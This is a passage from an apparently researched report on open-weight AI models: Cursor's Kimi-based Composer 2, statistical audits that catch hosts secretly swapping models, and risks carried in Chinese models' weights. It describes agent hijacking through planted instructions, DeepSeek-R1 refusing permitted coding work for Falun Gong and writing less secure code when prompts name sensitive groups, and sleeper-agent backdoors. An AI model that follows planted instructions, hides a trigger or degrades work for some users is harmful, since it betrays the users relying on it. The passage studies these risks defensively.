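The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Cursor made the model. Cursor compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently it could run them. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor then trained it further on code, first with passages of 32,000 tokens and then with passages of up to 256,000, and finished with a short round on example coding tasks.

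Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, where it could edit files, run commands and search the code. Cursor scored the attempts and adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely. It also rewarded clear communication and penalised wasted effort, counting extra steps most heavily on easy tasks. Fireworks AI ran the model during this stage. After every training step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

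| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | None | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tested by Cursor | 58.2 | 75.8 | No figure |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. This is the test most like its training, and outsiders can't check it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored less than one point above the score Moonshot had published for the original Kimi model. Cursor seems to have made Kimi much better at working inside Cursor and only somewhat better at programming in general, which may be enough for a company that sells Cursor.

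The later Composer 2.5 shows how large the difference in cost can be. In tests reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it cost an average of 44 cents per task in its fast mode, while Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14. On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% and Claude scored 64.8%.

Cursor didn't tell customers at launch that its model was built on Kimi. Co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek, and the technical report names the base model. Moonshot didn't complain, and said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it was proud Kimi had provided the foundation. Moonshot had authorised the arrangement, so the omission is poor evidence that Cursor broke the licence.

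Cursor may not rely on Moonshot's open model for long. It is now training new models from scratch under a partnership with SpaceX, which has a right to buy Cursor. The open model let Cursor compete while it built up the skill and computing power to train its own.

### A check on closed suppliers, or a cheaper second choice

People who see open models as a check on a few powerful suppliers can point to Cursor. An open base model lets a customer with enough data and money stop buying from a closed developer without first spending hundreds of millions of dollars on its own. Smaller customers benefit less directly, since most can't train their own model, but they can buy Cursor's Composer or threaten to switch.

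Others argue that open models arrive late and are used mainly for low-value work. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-model use on OpenRouter was for role-play and storytelling, and concluded that closed models capture the high-value tasks. But they judged value largely by price. A cheap translation can be worth a great deal to its user, and a low price may only reflect competition among hosts. Open models are also used for coding at Cursor and legal work at Harvey, which are hard to describe as low-value.

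It is less certain that open models will keep catching up. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' latest improvements. It also argues that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) is getting harder, because much of a coding agent's skill now comes from training environments that the developer can hide.

Taboga adds a mathematical reason. If a copied model has a probability ε of straying from its teacher's behaviour at each step, then over T steps

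**chance of straying at least once = 1 − (1 − ε)^T**

If a model trained to copy a stronger model's successes has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will do so in about 10% of 10-step tasks but 63% of 100-step tasks. Copying successes doesn't teach it how to recover. This should hold open models back most on long agent tasks. Yet Moonshot's K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. Either Moonshot did more than copy answers, or copying works better than this calculation suggests.

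### Whether developers will keep publishing their best models

Open models can restrain closed developers only if someone keeps publishing good ones. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its short-term costs to developers, so developers must be publishing mainly for later gains. A company that no longer expects those gains, or needs income sooner, has good reason to stop publishing.

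Alibaba has already tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud while publishing others. Moonshot and Baidu started with closed models and later opened models, so Chinese developers are not generally retreating from open release. Moonshot holds back less than Alibaba, giving itself a head start of 11 or 12 days over other hosts.

If a developer stops publishing weights, its older models stay available, but they become weaker alternatives each time closed models improve. In the law firm's case, if a new GPT raised the value of each summary by 50 cents and no open model matched the improvement, OpenAI could charge up to 50 cents more per summary before the firm had reason to leave. A host could offset some of that increase by cutting the old model's price, but even offering it for free would lower the most OpenAI could charge by only 45 cents.

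## Whether different hosts serve the same model

Hosts charge very different prices for what they all call the same model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 24 companies that sell Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for between $0.12 and $2.52 per million tokens. Those prices are comparable only if every host runs GLM-5.3 and runs it properly, but customers can see only the text that comes back. Price competition also gives hosts a reason to save on computing in ways customers won't notice.

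### Honest differences and substitution

Software draws a model's answer at random from the probabilities the model calculates, so no prompt has a single correct output. A host has perfect fidelity if it draws from the same probabilities as a reference copy, meaning the published weights run as the developer intended:

**P(answer | prompt) at the host = P(answer | prompt) for the reference copy, for every prompt**

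Honest hosts often miss this standard. They may penalise repeated words, insert their own instructions, or choose a different temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. They may also use an outdated chat template, the text that shows the model who wrote each message and which tools it can use. Numerical precision and chips vary too. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts with random choice switched off, and compared the answers with those from their own copies of two models. The answers never matched exactly, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of cheating.

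Substitution means billing for one model and secretly answering with a cheaper one, such as an older release or a smaller model. A host can do this for only a fraction ρ of requests, which makes its output a mixture:

**P(answer) at the host = (1 − ρ) × P(answer) for the claimed model + ρ × P(answer) for the cheaper model**

Some hosts openly label their GLM-5.3 service as quantized to four bits, so customers can choose whether to use it. Auditors disagree about whether an undisclosed four-bit copy is still the same model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, treat it as a substitute that an audit should detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, include eight-bit and four-bit copies among the set-ups an honest host might use. The same service could therefore fail the first audit and pass the second.

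### Simple checks that don't work

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably show which version a host is serving. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers could identify their family and developer, but were correct about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model output a false name.

Cai and colleagues then trained text classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a model's style, to tell each of four models from its eight-bit quantized copies. They used 10,000 samples from each version. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, researchers had used the same technique to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, so it can detect a swap between model families but not this kind of quantization.

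Benchmark scores were little better for detecting a substituted model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test in its original form and 77.8% at eight bits. On a graduate-level science test, the eight-bit copy scored higher than the original. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

### Comparing samples of answers

Model equality testing looks for differences between two collections of answers. In the version that auditors use most:

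1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy, and collects several answers to each from both.
2. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same character or token.
3. The auditor calculates **average match within the host's answers + average match within the reference answers − 2 × average match between the two**.
4. The auditor shuffles the labels "host" and "reference" hundreds of times and repeats the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

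Suppose two reference answers typically agree at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two of the host's answers, but a host answer and a reference answer agree at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if the host's answers and the reference answers came from the same model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the method and published a million answers from five models, including answers from quantized copies and commercial services. Zhu and colleagues write that the method flagged public services that deviated from the published weights. That audit is now out of date because hosts sell different models and have updated their software, but the method is still in use.

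The test's main weakness is that it can miss a host that substitutes a different model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers with answers from an eight-bit copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it wrongly flags an honest host. Sending the same prompt many times also looks unusual, so a host could notice the audit and serve the advertised model until it ended.

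### Ranking one answer among many

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the host, so an audit can look like ordinary traffic. The auditor runs each prompt repeatedly on the reference copy instead.

The test scores each answer by how unlikely it is according to the reference copy. At every position, the reference copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. If a four-token answer contains tokens ranked 1, 1, 3 and 1, it scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0.27.

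Suppose the host's answer scores 0.27 and the auditor has ten reference answers to the same prompt. Seven score lower, one also scores 0.27 and two score higher. A random number between 0 and 1 settles the tie. If it is 0.5, then

**percentile = (7 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.75**

One percentile reveals nothing, but over many prompts a faithful host's percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts the n percentiles from smallest to largest, calls them r₁ to rₙ, and measures how uneven they are:

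**ω² = 1 ÷ 12n + the sum over i of ((2i − 1) ÷ 2n − rᵢ)²**

| Host | Percentiles on five prompts, sorted | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.83 |

With five prompts, a host serving the same model as the reference copy would exceed about 0.45 only one time in 20. Host A passes, but Host B fails because all its answers are more unexpected than most of the reference copy's.

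Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, with 100 reference answers to each. They varied the share of answers that came from an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that could not tell the models apart would still score about 0.05 from false alarms.

| What the host changed | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit copy | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
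| Four-bit copy | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Hidden instruction to ignore safety training | No figure | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

The test could not detect eight-bit copies of two of the three models. It was much better at detecting changes that matter more to users. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, whether harmless or harmful, within the first pass through the data.

On real services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita, but it doesn't show why they differed. The cause can be minor, as it was at Hugging Face's own inference service. Model equality testing flagged the service's Mistral model every time, while the rank test flagged it only 19% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, model equality testing flagged the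 model only 21% of the time.

The experiments didn't include a host that knew how the rank test worked. Such a host might use the cheaper model only for prompts on which that model's answers would look normal.

### Allowing for honest settings

Host B might be honest but running the right model at a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, which would make all its answers look somewhat unexpected. API-TAIL, a method from Mei and colleagues in October 2026, tries to distinguish this from partial substitution, in which a host answers some requests with a different model. Partial substitution leaves most answers normal and makes a few very strange, while a different temperature shifts the whole batch.

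The auditor sends the host 200 prompts and runs each answer through the reference copy to calculate

**z = (how surprising the answer was − how surprising it should have been on average) ÷ standard deviation**

The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the batch's total z closest to zero. This corrects for most of the effect of the host's settings. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the host if there are too many.

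Mei and colleagues set the threshold for too many outliers by simulating honest audits under 16 to 19 plausible set-ups and using the set-up that produced the most. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest batch of 200 answers would contain about 0.3 outliers, meaning answers with z above 3. The thresholds had to be five to eight because repetition penalties and added instructions also produce outliers. These higher thresholds make small frauds hard to catch. If a host substitutes 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the cheaper model, and on short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the audit flags the host only if there are at least eight outliers.

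The next table shows how often the method caught a host that replaced 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers.

| Cheaper model | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| The same release from Alibaba's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses fewer parameters per token | 73% | 100% |
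| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The most interesting result is the zero detection rate for the old model. Even with 25% of answers substituted and 400 requests, the test detected that substitution only 7% of the time, so a pass would give little reassurance to a customer who feared a quiet downgrade to an older model. Yet answers from nominally the same old model at another host were fairly easy to detect, so the two hosts' default settings probably differed.

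False alarms were rare. Of the 26 services that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the method flagged none in more than 6.9% of audits. Before they added repetition penalties to the honest set-ups, the method flagged Alibaba's own service in 27% of audits of short answers. A host that openly adds its own instructions still failed most audits. Four-bit services almost always passed on short answers, but on longer answers the method flagged five four-bit Gemma services in between 2% and 53% of audits.

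When Mei and colleagues calibrated their versions of the two older tests to tolerate the same honest set-ups, neither test caught any 10% substitution in 200 requests. Zhu and colleagues' higher detection rates therefore depend on knowing the host's settings. Mei and colleagues measured their own detection rates on mixtures they made themselves, and they used documentation and a short probe to judge which services were honest, so their study can't show how many hosts cheat.

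### Why the audit needs open weights

All three methods need a reference copy of the model, which anyone can get if the weights are open. Using that copy is also cheap. An API-TAIL audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip. Even for K3, a university or a large customer could easily afford to rent the necessary server for a few hours.

With a closed model, outsiders can compare a reseller with the developer's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Using equality testing, they found that the models one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's versions on both mathematics and science questions. They add that passing the test wouldn't prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.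 Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own API this way, because it is the only reference.

Hosts can also help customers check which model they are getting. Some return the probability of each token, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software, but Amazon's Bedrock did not when they checked in March 2025. Hosts can also use a trusted execution environment, a secure mode in which the chip certifies which software and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' test on one NVIDIA H100 with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3%. The customer then has to trust the chipmaker instead of the host, and the host has to agree to offer this mode.

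### How much accuracy customers lose

Statistical tests can detect differences that no customer would care about. Benchmarks are worse at detecting model substitution but better at showing whether the service works well enough for its users.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an early example. In August 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) described tests by Artificial Analysis in which hosts' median scores on a mathematics competition ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. The lowest score came from CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because it ran an old version of vLLM that used medium reasoning effort even when high was requested. Microsoft fixed the problem, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days.

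Artificial Analysis now measures hosts more systematically. It runs a reference copy of the official weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, publishes the set-up, and gives each host the same three tests: calling software tools, answering very hard academic questions, and finding information in long documents. A host's score is its average result as a percentage of the reference copy's. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis repeats each test 3 to 25 times and calculates a confidence interval, so that small random differences don't count against a host.

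Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives results for 15 hosts as of November 2026. The table compares the results for six of them with their mathematics scores in 2025.

| Host | Mathematics, 15 August 2025 | Mathematics, 20 August 2025 | Share of the reference copy's accuracy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
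| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | No figure | 83.3% | 78% |

In the table, Amazon went from near the bottom to the top, and Together AI did almost the reverse. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that Together AI got worse, but it suggests that a host's good result on one test and date is a poor predictor of its next result. Large, reputable companies are at both the top and the bottom of the rankings.

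Most of the causes that Artificial Analysis (2026) identified when it launched the index in August were configuration problems. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 set such a low limit on answer length that the model reached it while still reasoning, and scored half the reference result or less on the hard questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b mishandled tool calls and scored 22% on that test, compared with 37% for the reference copy. Averaging can hide such a failure. A host that scored 22% on tool calls and matched the reference on everything else would still score 86% overall, though a company building software agents would get about 40% fewer successful tool calls.

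Hosts don't generally match the reference less closely when they serve Chinese models. Of 25 GLM-5.3 services with a score, 22 reached 95% to 99% of the reference, while the other three reached 77%, 73% and 67%. The lowest-scoring service was the most expensive, at $34.52 per test task. Multiverse Computing charged the least, $0.45 per task, and reached 96%. Supernova's two four-bit services reached 99%. Price and advertised precision are therefore weak predictors of accuracy.

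Hosts agree even more closely on K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts all 11 hosts between 95% and 101%, with Moonshot's own service at 100%. One likely reason is that Moonshot published K3 at about four bits per weight, so hosts would save little by compressing it further. These scores make it very unlikely that any host has replaced K3 entirely with an inferior model, but they can't rule out substitution on a small share of requests. A host that sent 5% of requests to a model half as accurate would still score 97.5%.

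Configuration errors are the better-documented danger for customers. A customer would expose many of these errors by trying a few dozen of its own tasks on each candidate host, including any that use tools or need long answers. The trial is worth repeating from time to time, because a host can change its software without notice.

### Moonshot's checks on its hosts

When a host runs a model badly, users may blame the developer. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot responded to this problem with its K2 models. Users reported strange benchmark results, many of which came from using the wrong temperature and related settings. Moonshot first enforced the right settings on its own API and checked that applications sent the model's earlier reasoning back. It then tested a range of hosts and found widespread gaps between them and its own API. It warned that trust in open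 models would "inevitably collapse" if users couldn't tell a bad model from a bad installation.

Moonshot also publishes a verifier that tests hosts' tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the responses with a record of Moonshot's own. Its measures include whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the calls follow the required format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in November 2025, K2 Thinking made 1,958 calls on Moonshot's API and 1,703 on Fireworks, 13% fewer, all in a valid format. Without crashing, an agent on Fireworks might have answered from memory where Moonshot's version would have looked something up.

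Some of the trouble came from Moonshot's own files. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a programmer's account of trying to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, recommends using only copies of K2 with chat templates updated after certain dates. A host could therefore run an earlier download carefully and still handle tools worse than Moonshot's API did.

With K2.6, in April 2026, Moonshot released a wider set of six tests covering settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming. It kept the programming test private because of the software it depends on. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models so that they can fix problems before launch, and has promised a public table of results. Moonshot sells the API used as the standard, so it could gain if other hosts score badly. But it now also has revenue-sharing deals with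 some hosts for K3, and earns more when those hosts keep their customers. Artificial Analysis' independent reference copy helps check for bias in either direction.

### Safety tests on a single host

A safety test run on one host measures the host's settings and software as well as the model's weights. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a blog post by ndurner, compares security evaluations of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on two set-ups. The results sometimes differed by ten percentage points or more, which could decide whether a model passes. The set-ups used different chips and different serving software, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

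Deliberate changes, such as the hidden instructions and harmful fine-tuning in Zhu and colleagues' study, could matter more because they would make a safety result from another host useless. To learn about behaviour that every faithful copy shares, an evaluator should test a reference copy and publish the version of the weights, the template and the settings. Checking whether a particular company's service is safe requires testing that service, and testing it again after the company changes it.

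## Risks that depend on the host and risks carried in the weights

A company that uses a DeepSeek model through an American host avoids only some of the risks people associate with Chinese AI. Some risks depend on the host, which means that running identical weights elsewhere removes them. If DeepSeek stores a customer's prompts in China, for example, the customer can end the exposure by moving to another host of the same model. Other risks are carried in the weights and appear in every faithful copy. If a model has been trained to produce text denying that China detained Uyghurs, it will do so on a server in Virginia too.

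A host can still reduce a risk carried in the weights, for instance by checking the model's answers before customers see them, but only on its own service.

### Prompts and files stored in China

DeepSeek's privacy policy says the company keeps users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) explains that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The Chinese government could therefore demand this data, although the law doesn't show that it has. Poor security may also expose the data to outsiders. VentureBeat reports that the security company Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database and that another company, NowSecure, found flaws in the iPhone app. A copy of the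 model running outside DeepSeek's service has none of these problems.

Suppose the law firm from earlier sections wants a DeepSeek model to summarize a confidential contract. If it uses DeepSeek's API, the contract goes to China. If it uses Amazon's Bedrock, the contract goes to Amazon, and DeepSeek need not receive anything. But an American host can also log prompts, and American courts and agencies can compel it to disclose what it holds, sometimes without the customer's knowledge. Using Bedrock therefore changes which company holds the contract and which government can demand it. The firm may gain better legal protection, but it still depends on Amazon's promises. If the firm runs the model on its own machine, no outside company has the contract, and a court could still order its disclosure but would have to direct the order to the firm.

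Politicians often don't make this distinction. Two members of the US House Intelligence Committee warned state governors in March 2025 that DeepSeek's "users are unknowingly sharing highly sensitive, proprietary information with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, according to Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Even if the warning is applied only to DeepSeek's own app, it equates storing data in China with giving it to the party. The claim is wrong about people who use a copy of the model on Amazon's servers or a laptop.

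### What governments restricted

The early restrictions mostly concerned DeepSeek's service. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block on DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator wanted to know what personal data DeepSeek collected and whether the company stored it in China, according to Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?*. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reports that South Korea stopped downloads of the app the next month and that several American states banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices.

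| Government | Date | Restriction | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Nationwide block by the privacy regulator | DeepSeek's service, mainly the app |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Halt to downloads | The app |
| Australia | February 2025 | Ban on all government devices | Mainly the app |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Ban on public bodies using any DeepSeek service | The app and the API |
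| NASA and the US Navy | Early 2025 | Block on employees' use of the chatbot | The chatbot |
| US Department of Homeland Security | July 2026, published in October | Removal from federal civilian systems and purchasing | The service and other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology |

Someone running downloaded weights on a private server in Rome or Seoul wasn't using the DeepSeek service that the Italian and South Korean governments had restricted. The Pentagon seems to have made the same distinction. According to the news aggregator CryptoRank, it restricted DeepSeek's technology but let staff use the model through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that doesn't connect directly to Chinese servers.

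The order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) goes further. It covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), which seems to include a derivative hosted entirely in the United States. Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* reports that the order's definition includes model weights, with exceptions for some research, testing and national-security work, and that the order does not restrict private use. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, says the order never uses the word "weights". Both could be right if a broader term in the order, such as "implementations", covers weights.

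DHS gave three reasons for banning DeepSeek: the transfer of data to China, possible malware and the overall risk to federal systems (Johnson 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). The transfer of data justifies banning the app and the API, but an agency that runs the weights on its own servers sends no data to DeepSeek. To justify removing that copy too, DHS needs a risk carried in the weights.

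### Censorship and slant in the weights

Chinese rules give developers a reason to train political limits into their models. Remler describes 2023 measures that require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that subverts state power. Developers must also pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public in China. They could comply by filtering their service, training the model, or both, but only training affects people who download the weights.

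In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The absolute rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

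Language made an even bigger difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. CAISI found that its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with V3.1's. But they suggest that a bank in Taipei using the model in Chinese could find quite a different amount of slant from a bank in Chicago using the same weights in English. An evaluator who tests only in English would miss much of the slant.

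A model can also censor by refusing to write something, which a count of repeated talking points would probably miss. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to write social media posts based on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. For comparison, it also used 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Each claim appeared in four differently worded requests. An answer counted as compliant if it kept the claim at full strength or exaggerated it.

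| Model | Compliance on uncontroversial claims | Compliance on claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 97% |

GPT-5.6's 18-point fall shows that a moderate drop doesn't necessarily mean Chinese censorship, since some models respond cautiously to contentious subjects. DeepSeek and Kimi fell much further. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, however, treated claims critical of China almost like any others and did better than GPT-5.6 on this measure. That result contradicts Remler's claim that ideological alignment with the party is deepening with every new model.

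Quelle and colleagues reached all the models through OpenRouter, so the table shows the combined effect of the weights and whatever the host added. They also tested only in English. CAISI's method isolates the weights better. In its 2026 tests of Chinese models, it downloaded the files from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it rented. It warned that tests of the developers' APIs might give different results.

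How much a model's slant matters depends on the task. It is unlikely to matter in a tool that sorts invoices. But Cyril Gorlla, chief executive of the AI company CTGT, told Semafor that financial firms worry about how a model would describe risk in China's property sector (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

### Agents that follow an attacker's instructions

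An AI agent that reads email or web pages may find instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for cases where such instructions lead the agent to do something harmful, such as sending the user's private data to a stranger. The model has to distinguish the user's request from text that merely looks like one. How well it does so depends largely on its training, so the weakness is present on any host that runs the weights.

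In NIST's September 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A company can't work out from the ratio alone how often its own agent would fail, because failure rates of 12% and 1% give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

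Newer evidence doesn't support using the result as an argument against Chinese models in general, though this has become common. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported on a test with four malicious tasks, which CAISI hid in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of cases and then tried it on another set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

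NIST published its DeepSeek results with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so readers had some reason to distrust the comparison. CAISI's favourable result for a Chinese model makes its testing more credible. CAISI also checked its copy of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks, so a faulty installation is less likely.

However, the 2026 comparison with American models doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. CAISI tested Claude and GPT-5.5 with the protections their developers add to the service, but tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added protections. The comparison is fair for a company deciding between paying for Claude and running GLM-5.2 itself, but it can't show how much of the American models' advantage comes from training, or how close GLM-5.2 would come to them if its host added similar protections.

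The operator also controls how much harm a hijacked agent can do. If a hospital's agent can read appointment requests but can't send email or open patient records, an attacker who takes it over gains little. A hijacked agent with the same weights but access to every mailbox would be far more dangerous.

### Code quality when prompts mention sensitive subjects

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CrowdStrike ran the raw 671-billion-parameter model directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app or API.

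CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to each model five times, for 30,250 answers per model, and another AI model scored the security of the code. That AI model correctly classified the code as vulnerable or not in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also scored.

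Without any trigger words, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. R1 gave 250 answers for each description, so 68 were vulnerable in the Tibet case, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the usual rate.

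Even if none of the 121 descriptions had any effect, a test at the 5% level would flag about six of them by chance. The pattern across descriptions is therefore better evidence than any single result. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, all led to significantly less secure code.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. It often wrote a complete plan for the task in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. CrowdStrike had added no filter that could have caused the refusals, so they must have come from the weights.

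CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, and that this association then affected the code it writes. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Either way, a Uyghur charity would get worse code on average from any faithful copy of the model, whoever hosts it.

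R1 dates from January 2025, and its results don't necessarily apply to DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3. To check whether it is affected, a company can fairly cheaply run the same coding tasks with and without its name, location and customers in the prompt.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input that makes a model behave in a way its trainer has concealed. It might be a date, a company's name or a meaningless string of characters. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

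Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Albergotti writes that officials fear backdoors that could extract users' information, but that no solid evidence has ever established this. CrowdStrike's triggers are a poor example of a backdoor because they are ordinary words that make insecure code somewhat more common, probably by accident. A saboteur would want a phrase that nobody uses by chance and that reliably produces the intended effect. But CrowdStrike's results show that irrelevant words can change the security of the code a released model writes without the user noticing.

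Testing can limit how often a model misbehaves on ordinary inputs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

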